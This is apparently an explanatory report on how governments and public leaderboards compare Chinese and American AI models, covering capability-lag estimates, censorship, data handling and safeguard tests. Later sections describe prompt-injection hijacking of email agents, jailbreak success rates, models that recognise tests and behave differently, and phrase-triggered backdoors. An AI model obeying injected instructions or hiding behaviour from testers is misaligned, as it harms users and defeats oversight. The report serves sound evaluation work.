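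A more serious weakness is that the formula gives each model a single ability, which implies that the better of two models is better at everything. V4-Pro scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but much lower on PortBench. Its overall score of 800, against 999 for Opus 4.6, is a compromise between these results.

The result depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives each of the five domains the same weight and divides it equally among that domain's benchmarks. Mathematics therefore counts for as much as software engineering, although every model in the V4-Pro comparison solved at least 90% of the mathematics tasks. ARC-AGI-2 carried about a fifth of the weight because it was the only abstract-reasoning benchmark among the nine.

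### How points become months

To estimate the capability lag, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It then fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, those that scored higher than any earlier model from the same country. A Chinese model's lag is how many months before its release the American line reached the same score.

V4-Pro's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4-Pro and scored 460 points more, so the best American models had gained nearly 60 points a month since GPT-5. At that rate, V4-Pro's 28-point margin of error equals only about half a month of progress. But that margin covers only statistical error, and choosing other benchmarks can change the estimated lag by several months.

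The gap in ability behind a given lag also depends on how fast American models improve. If American developers began to gain 80 points a month, a Chinese developer that stayed eight months behind would be 640 points behind instead of 460, and the ratio of the odds would rise from 14 to 40. A lag of eight months shows only how long ago American models were at V4-Pro's current level. It doesn't mean that DeepSeek will match GPT-5.5 in eight months.

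### The first tests: DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models cost more to use. NIST (2025) also discussed weak safeguards and Chinese propaganda at length in its announcement.

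In December 2025 CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released a month earlier. The table below shows its scores alongside those of GPT-5 and two of the DeepSeek models.

| Benchmark (% solved) | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
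| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

The four models are almost equal on general knowledge, but on Cybench the best Chinese score is little more than half of GPT-5's. DeepSeek's score on SWE-Bench Verified more than doubled between R1 and V3.1, which came out in the same year.

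CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. In the same evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of eight benchmarks.

### V4-Pro: close on one test, far behind on another

The evaluation of V4-Pro appeared on 1 May 2026, within weeks of the model's release. It has influenced estimates of the lag more than CAISI's other tests have, because it gave the lag in months and contradicted the developer's account. The table shows seven of the nine benchmarks.

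| Benchmark (% solved) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held-out) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
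| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Overall score in points | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro came much closer to GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, where the models scored 90% and 96%, than on PortBench, where they scored 44% and 78%. Part of the reason is that GPQA-Diamond has become too easy. Every model scored at least 87%, which leaves little room for a gap. The six-point difference can also matter more than it seems to, because V4-Pro gave two and a half times as many wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond as GPT-5.5.

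Contamination could also contribute, since GPQA-Diamond's questions are public, unlike PortBench's, and a model may have seen them in training. But the pattern is not unique to Chinese models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, had nearly the same pattern as V4-Pro, with 87% on GPQA-Diamond and 41% on PortBench. The simplest explanation is that long software jobs separate the best models from the next best more clearly than science questions do.

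V4-Pro looked stronger in DeepSeek's own tests than in CAISI's. By CAISI's reading, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI's own suite put it level with GPT-5. The six-month gap between these estimates comes mostly from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek hadn't reported results for PortBench, the held-out part of ARC-AGI-2 or CTF-Archive-Diamond, and V4-Pro did badly on all three. The numbers DeepSeek did report don't seem to be false, since CAISI could reproduce the one result it checked.

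CAISI slightly exaggerated the disagreement, though. DeepSeek had written that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months, and CAISI estimated eight, so the two differed by two to five months. CAISI also illustrated the contrast with a chart that sets the benchmarks DeepSeek chose beside those from CAISI's own suite on which V4-Pro lags. The eight-month estimate uses the whole suite, but the chart shows only selected results from both sides.

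### GLM-5.2: a shorter lag on a different set of tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, and NIST (2026) published a summary on 17 July. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, then four months old.

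GLM-5.2 was hardly better than V4-Pro on the tests given to both, so the change in the estimated overall lag from eight months to six is not good evidence that the lag has fallen. On all seven shared benchmarks in software, science and mathematics, the differences between the two models' scores could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 scored higher on CTF-Archive-Diamond, with 39% against 32%.

CAISI had also changed the test suite. It added ExploitBench, another cyber benchmark, and dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4-Pro had been far behind. The suite no longer had an abstract reasoning domain, which had been a fifth of the total. The new mix of tests may therefore explain some of the apparent catching up. To separate this effect from real catching up, CAISI would have to publish lags for both models on both suites.

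Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed in the assessment that it probably was. Z.ai had also claimed that the model's ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker there than even the older Opus 4.6.

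### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: cyber tests only

Moonshot AI let people use Kimi K3 from 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, without waiting for the weights. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited them to a few cyber tests, so their results don't show how good Kimi K3 is at science, mathematics or ordinary programming.

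On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the benchmark's highest level on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Some commentators think distillation may be one reason Kimi K3 did worse on these tests than elsewhere.

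UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary, with good reason. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was also three points higher than the 21.4% CAISI had given it two weeks earlier. That difference is more than three times the standard error CAISI had stated, which suggests that the set-up had changed in some way.

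The size of the gap also depends on which American models are compared. In CAISI's earlier run, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. Kimi K3's 32% is much closer to GPT-5.5's score than to the scores of the leading group in the joint test.

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. CAISI published an assessment of its cyber capabilities on 17 September and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues of Anthropic noted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). This assessment is the latest test of a Chinese model on NIST's list of updates. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

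### Britain's estimate of the lag

UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. In practice this makes little difference, because the two open-weight models in its July 2026 analysis, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, were Chinese and the closed models it matched them with were American. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months. The institute had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

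The estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short cyber tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second is a simulated attack on a company network, the same 32-step exercise that the testers later gave Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and wasn't a leading cyber model even then, so V4-Pro's lag on this exercise was longer than the headline range of four to seven months.

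UK AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the cyber skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long task. The institute thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It also warns against applying the result beyond cyber.

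UK AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, in UK AISI's case on the short tasks. Their work isn't fully independent, because they test some models together and CAISI runs its agents with Inspect, a testing program that UK AISI hosts. But estimates from outside government are similar. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put open-weight models four to eight months behind overall. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

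GLM-5.3's longer lag doesn't prove that Chinese developers are falling behind, because Epoch AI's index uses a different mix of tests. A growing lag would still fit with American progress in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever seen. The institute cautioned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

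### Objections to the V4-Pro test

Nobody outside CAISI can check the PortBench results, because the agency wrote the tasks, keeps them private and does the scoring. CAISI has promised a detailed description of the benchmark, but others would need the tasks themselves to repeat the test. If CAISI published the tasks, they could end up in models' training data and inflate later scores.

CAISI's best defence is that its case doesn't rest on PortBench alone. V4-Pro was also far behind on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an outside foundation. It did badly on the public CTF-Archive-Diamond too, although CAISI ran only some of its tasks and used item response theory to estimate the rest. So V4-Pro does seem to trail GPT-5.5 by a wide margin on some tasks. The exact figure of eight months is less certain, because private benchmarks made up between a quarter and a third of the weight. CAISI could remove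 much of the doubt by letting a trusted outsider, such as a university laboratory, run PortBench in private.

CAISI's cost comparison is easier to criticise. It found that V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4-Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. The price condition removed the models against which V4-Pro would have looked cheapest. The criteria also excluded GPT-5, which CAISI otherwise treats as V4-Pro's equal.

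CAISI reasons that a price comparison makes sense only between models of similar ability, and GPT-5.4 mini's overall score of 749 is close to V4-Pro's 800. The comparison is reasonable for a customer choosing between these two models. But UK AISI compared V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, which was about as good at short cyber tasks, and found that Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per solved task ($12.50 versus $0.28). DeepSeek seems to have cut its prices between the two tests, but much of the difference between the two results comes from comparing V4-Pro with a cheap American model in one test and an expensive one in the other.

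The third objection is that CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers the export controls on chips, and that NIST lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among CAISI's tasks. But it isn't obvious which result CAISI's superiors would prefer, because a long lag suggests that the controls are working and a short one can justify making them stricter.

CAISI has also published findings unfavourable to American companies. In September 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive than American ones, but seven months later it found V4-Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on most tests. It also said a Chinese model was probably the best open-weight model in the world. Its commitment to a fixed set of benchmarks makes the results harder to skew, though outsiders can't confirm when CAISI chose them. Political pressure, if there is any, is more likely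 to affect which models the agency tests and which findings it emphasises than the scores.

### What the tests can't measure

Government testers depend on what Chinese companies release. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety and security, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment almost five weeks after the announcement. If a company keeps its best model for internal use, government testers can't assess it. American companies may also keep their best models internal, so the lag between the two countries' released models may differ from the lag between the best models they have built.

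The selection also favours open-weight models. The Chinese models on NIST's list come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The list omits Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and ByteDance's closed flagships, although ByteDance has more money for computing than any of those three companies. Testing closed models would reveal private test tasks to their developers. The official estimates of the Chinese lag therefore cover only companies that publish their weights, and would not change even if a closed Chinese model were better than all of theirs.

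American models also have an advantage in some of the comparisons. For the capability tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the testers used versions of the closed American models that ordinary customers can't get, without system-level safeguards, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. Removing these filters makes sense for comparing what developers in the two countries can build, because a refusal would otherwise count as a failure. But in cyber tasks, the gap between what the public can do with an American model and with a Chinese one is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

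A capability score is also weak evidence of how a model behaves outside the test. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A model could solve every task in PortBench and still write less secure code for some users than for others, because PortBench's hidden tests check only whether the program works.

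## Government tests of censorship, data handling and safeguards

Governments also test whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese state's positions, whether they help people who want to do harm, and what happens to users' data. The results depend on how people reach the model. Someone who downloads the weights gets only what the developer trained into them, while a user of the company's chatbot also depends on the app, the company's servers and any filters that run there.

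| Finding | Where it comes from | If users run the weights themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow Chinese state positions | Training | They continue unless someone retrains the model |
| Blocked questions and deleted answers | Filters on the company's servers | They stop |
| Refusals of dangerous requests | Training and server filters | Only the trained refusals remain, and users can remove them |
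| Obedience to an attacker's instructions | Training and the software around the model | It continues, though better software can reduce it |
| Collection of location data or screenshots | The app | It stops |
| Storage of chats in China | The company's servers | It stops |

### Agreement with the Chinese state

The Washington Times (2025) reported that in 2023 the Chinese government told AI companies to teach their models "core socialist values". Chinese models are therefore already known to censor, but tests can show how much, on which subjects and in which languages.

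CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the trade site iHLS. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The narratives were therefore in the weights, so users can't avoid them by avoiding DeepSeek's app.

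CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi K2 Thinking two months later. It checks each answer against a list of party talking points, and the "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of talking points the model agrees with. An answer that agrees with one talking point out of four counts as 25%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Because the questions had changed, these scores can't be compared with those in the DeepSeek report.

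A score of 26% may reflect many answers with one talking point each or a few answers with nearly all of them, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers were propaganda. The score also measures what a model says better than what it leaves out. Under the published definition, a model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre agrees with no talking point, although it is clearly censored.

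Some censored answers look like ordinary information, so a reader who doesn't know the history may not notice that anything is missing. In *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025), China Media Project researchers asked DeepSeek R1, in Chinese, how many children had died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. The model answered rather than refusing, and its answer followed state media's framing of the disaster.

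Kimi K2 Thinking's low English score may understate how often it repeats party messaging. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies, a think tank, asked Chinese models about politics in China and other countries. Its paper, *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, found that Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers recited China's official positions and left out the other country. Significant party framing appeared in 24% of cases in English and more often in other languages. CAISI reported 7%, but it counted talking points rather than cases with significant framing, so both figures can be right.

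Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence operations, published *Guided Intelligence*, a study of what happens when other developers build on Chinese models. Its tests consistently showed that these developers struggled to remove the Chinese state's "guidance". The agency warned that, under the EU's current AI rules, Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives this way without knowing that a Chinese model was involved.

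Other research suggests that models derived from Chinese ones don't always keep the censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, described a DeepSeek model whose output denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The output of a model distilled from it cited evidence that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". This is compatible with the Swedish finding, since one developer can try to remove censorship and fail while another removes some by accident. A government that wants to buy a product built on Qwen or DeepSeek has to test that product, because results for the original model may not apply.

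### Hijacked agents

An attacker can hijack an agent that reads its user's email by planting instructions there that the agent then obeys. In the 2025 evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often on average as those running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The ratio alone doesn't show how serious the problem is, because it could mean 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%.

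GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, using whichever worked best in each situation, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. Finding one took more attempts with GLM-5.2 than with the other open-weight models, but fewer than with the American closed ones. The search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, and CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Z.ai may also have trained the model against the public attacks, which would protect users from those attacks but not necessarily from new ones.

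### Dangerous requests

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. In the 2025 tests, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, while the American models responded to 8%.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that CAISI gave it, each of which had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten longer tasks in which it had to develop working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without any stated bad purpose. Security researchers do the same work to find out which flaws are dangerous, so a model that always refused would be less useful to them as well as to attackers.

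GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the information was correct, so the result is weak evidence of how much a would-be attacker could learn.

Unlike in the capability tests, the American models had their developers' separate filters switched on. GLM-5.2 had no such filters because CAISI ran only the model's weights. The comparison is fair for judging what an attacker can get from each model, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. CAISI cautioned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Z.ai had published no results on either.

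In joint tests, UK AISI and US CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

Z.ai seems to have taken the problem more seriously with GLM-5.3, whose weights it held back for two weeks. It said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

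A month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution in releasing models of this kind, so its finding needs independent confirmation. But the finding doesn't contradict Z.ai's account, because screening and monitoring systems usually run on a company's servers, and people who download the weights can run the model without those systems.

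### Taiwan's inspection of five apps

On 16 November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's top intelligence agency, announced the results of an inspection of five Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's ERNIE Bot, known in Chinese as Yiyan (Focus Taiwan, 2025; Taipei Times, 2025). The bureau acted under the National Intelligence Services Act and worked with two police and investigation agencies. It assessed the apps against 15 indicators from the digital ministry's security standard for mobile apps, including excessive permissions, data sharing and access to biometric data.

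| App | Company | Indicators violated (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | Alibaba | 11 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 10 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 10 |
| Yiyan | Baidu | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 8 |

Common violations included requests for location data, the collection of screenshots and privacy terms that users could not reasonably refuse. The count gives every indicator equal weight, although most people would mind an app that collects screenshots more than one that reads the phone's model number. The bureau inspected only Chinese apps. Popular American apps also collect a lot of data, and without scores for them it is hard to tell how much worse the Chinese ones are.

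The bureau was mainly concerned that the apps could send personal data to servers in China, where the law requires companies to hand over data to the authorities on request. Inspecting a phone app can show what data it collects and where it sends that data, but not whether Chinese officials ever request it.

The bureau tested the models' content against ten indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center. It found that the models tended to take China's side on Taiwan and the South China Sea and avoided words such as "democracy" and "human rights". They also readily produced inflammatory or defamatory text and could, in some circumstances, carry out attacks on other computers. The bureau gave the statement that Taiwan is not a country as an example of disinformation, but that statement is Beijing's position in a political dispute. It listed the false claim that China's central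 government currently governs Taiwan under a different finding, as an example of taking China's official stance. Taiwan's government has reason to object to both statements, but a foreign agency reusing the results should separate factual errors from political positions.

Taiwan had already barred DeepSeek from government devices and premises in February 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs classed it as a product that endangers national cyber security under principles dating from 2019, and cited the risk of data leaking across borders. In the inspection, DeepSeek had the fewest violations of the five apps. The Taipei Times wrote on 17 November that no public-sector ban covered the other four. It also reported that the deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, said three days later that all government agencies were prohibited from using AI applications developed in China. She may have meant that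 the 2019 principles already covered those four apps.

### Data regulators in South Korea and Italy

Data protection authorities have a narrower task than intelligence agencies, and can demand answers from companies. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission examined DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. This included text users had typed, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used the service to improve security and the app's interface, and it stopped sending users' text there that month. The commission's finding is stronger evidence than a list of app permissions because it established who received the data, and DeepSeek changed its practice.

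Italy's regulator did not need to test DeepSeek's model to act under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It asked the companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The regulator found this answer completely insufficient, so in January 2025 it ordered them not to process Italians' data.

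In February 2025, China's foreign ministry responded to the restrictions by saying that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This doesn't address the Taiwanese bureau's concern, which was that Chinese law would require companies to hand over data.

These findings about apps don't apply to someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on their own computer. American politicians have sometimes blurred the difference between the app and the model. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes in a single sentence an app that "siphons data back" to China and a model that covertly censors. A ministry could stop the data transfer by hosting the model itself, but the model would still censor.

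### What the tests can miss

A test shows how one version of a model behaved with one set of software. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government IT agency, tested GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits. The model first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, worse than its predecessor. The testers then found that in 32 of 41 tasks it had never submitted anything for grading. They changed three settings, mostly affecting how their software handled the model's earlier reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34 with the same weights, 日本時事新聞 reported. The institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Safeguard tests can go wrong in the same way, because a model that fails to act for technical reasons may appear to have refused.

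Small samples add to the uncertainty. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks, but a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none in about one of every 18 ten-task tests (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056).

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anzen Research found in an independent audit of Kimi K3 that the model recognised tests almost every time. The model's rates of misaligned and persuasive behaviour also differed several-fold between two configurations, and some refusals came from the company hosting it.

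Test results seldom show what a developer intended. Chinese law explains the censorship, but R1-0528's weakness against jailbreaks could come from haste, a lack of money or a decision that safeguards didn't matter much. The results also go out of date. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 within two months, and a company can change a chatbot on its servers overnight without telling anyone, although downloaded weights stay the same.

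Hidden behaviour is the hardest to rule out. A developer could train a model to act normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase and then, for example, write insecure code. Testers who don't know the phrase could ask millions of questions without finding anything wrong. NIST says its testing body should assess adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour, but none of the results above come from testing for them.

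## Public rankings and the size of the gap

Government testers have published results for only a handful of Chinese models. Public rankings cover hundreds, often within days of a release, and many headlines about China's progress are based on them. In 2026, published estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models ranged from about 3 percent to about nine months. Much of the variation comes from differences in how people measure the gap, and less from disagreement about the models.

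### How the rankings work

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by votes. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the user picks the better answer, as Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026) explains. Arena then uses a statistical method called Bradley–Terry to turn millions of these votes into one rating per model. If a model's rating is d points higher than its opponent's, its expected share of the votes is:

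1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 40-point lead means winning about 56% of the votes, a 100-point lead 64% and a 400-point lead 91%. Each rating has a margin of error, and Arena treats models as tied if their margins overlap.

Arena tries to remove some biases from its votes. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena found that voters in these chats favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to, so it added a correction for each bias. It can't correct for taste in the same way, because taste is part of what the votes measure. A voter may prefer a confident, neatly laid out answer to a correct one, and few voters can check the answer to a hard question.

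Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs the models itself and combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index, a score from 0 to 100. In the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the index's weight, and argued that the index measures everyday usefulness better than it measures general ability.

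The research group Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles CAISI's but uses whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the same function as in CAISI's formula. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, and a benchmark on which every strong model scores close to the maximum has little effect on their ranking.

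LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, so that models are less likely to have trained on them, and checks answers against known solutions. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company, cites LiveBench in reports that give the gap as a percentage. The Stanford AI Index, an annual report, also gives the gap as a percentage.

### Where the leading models stand

The table shows scores from three of these sources. The Arena ratings come from the text ranking of Arena (2026), the index scores from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the ECI scores from Epoch AI.

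| Ranking | Date | Leading American model | High-scoring Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon 1,527 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro 1,481; GLM-5.3-Flash 1,476; DeepSeek V4-Pro 1,458 |
| Artificial Analysis | 17 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 60 | Kimi K3 57; GLM-5.2 51; DeepSeek V4-Pro 44 |
| ECI | August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 | Qwen3.7-Max 153.2; GLM-5.2 152.7; DeepSeek V4-Pro 149.7 |

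All of Arena's top 15 text models in November were American. The best Chinese model trailed the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, by 34 to 46 points, which means Gemini would win 55–57% of votes between the two. The exact gap is uncertain because the overview gives ratings only for the top 15 and for models that offer the best quality at their price. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is the highest-rated Chinese model listed, but an unlisted one may rate slightly higher, up to the 15th-place score of 1,493.

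Epoch AI's scores support CAISI's estimate that V4-Pro was eight months behind, since they also put it level with GPT-5. Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, was level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was six months older. The margins of error are large. Qwen3.7-Max's true score could be between 150.8 and 160.4, and American developers took about seven months to get from the bottom of that range to the top. But the ranges for other models are skewed in the same way, so part of the error is probably common to all of them and cancels out when they are compared.

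The newest Chinese models are harder to place. Arena added Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro to its web-development and agent rankings in late October, and MiniMax's M3.1-Flash to the web-development ranking a few days earlier. Neither was in the text ranking by 26 October. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max were all in the text ranking by the end of September, but none was in the top 15 in November. Qwen4-Max and MiniMax M4 are newer still. Among MiniMax's models, the November overview shows ranks only for old ones, the highest being M2.1 at 195th.

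The January version of Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 ranked eighth in the world when it came out, but other models overtook it, and by November it was 94th. Baidu has since released ERNIE 5.1 and ERNIE 5.5 Flash, so the old model's rank is a poor measure of how good Baidu's best model is now.

### Estimates of the gap in 2026

| Date | Publisher | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Epoch AI | ECI, all Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
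| March | Stanford AI Index | Best model from each country | 2.7% |
| April | DeepSeek | Its own reasoning tests of V4 | 3–6 months |
| April | Artificial Analysis | Its index, open-weight against closed models | 6 points |
| May | CAISI | Nine benchmarks, V4-Pro | 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | ECI, open-weight against closed models | 4 months, or 8 points |
| July | CAISI | A changed set of benchmarks, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
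| July | UK AISI | Cyber tests, open-weight against closed models | 4–7 months |
| July | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 | 1.5 months |
| July | scaling01 | ECI, Kimi K3 | 5.3 months |
| July | Bloomberg Intelligence | Benchmark scores for June | 6% |
| September | Mozilla | Length of tasks, open-weight against closed models | 4.4 months |
| October | Bloomberg Intelligence | Benchmark scores after V4.1 Flash | About 3% |
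| October | Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | Personal judgement | 2–3 months |
| November | Tom's Hardware | News analysis | May grow to 9 months |

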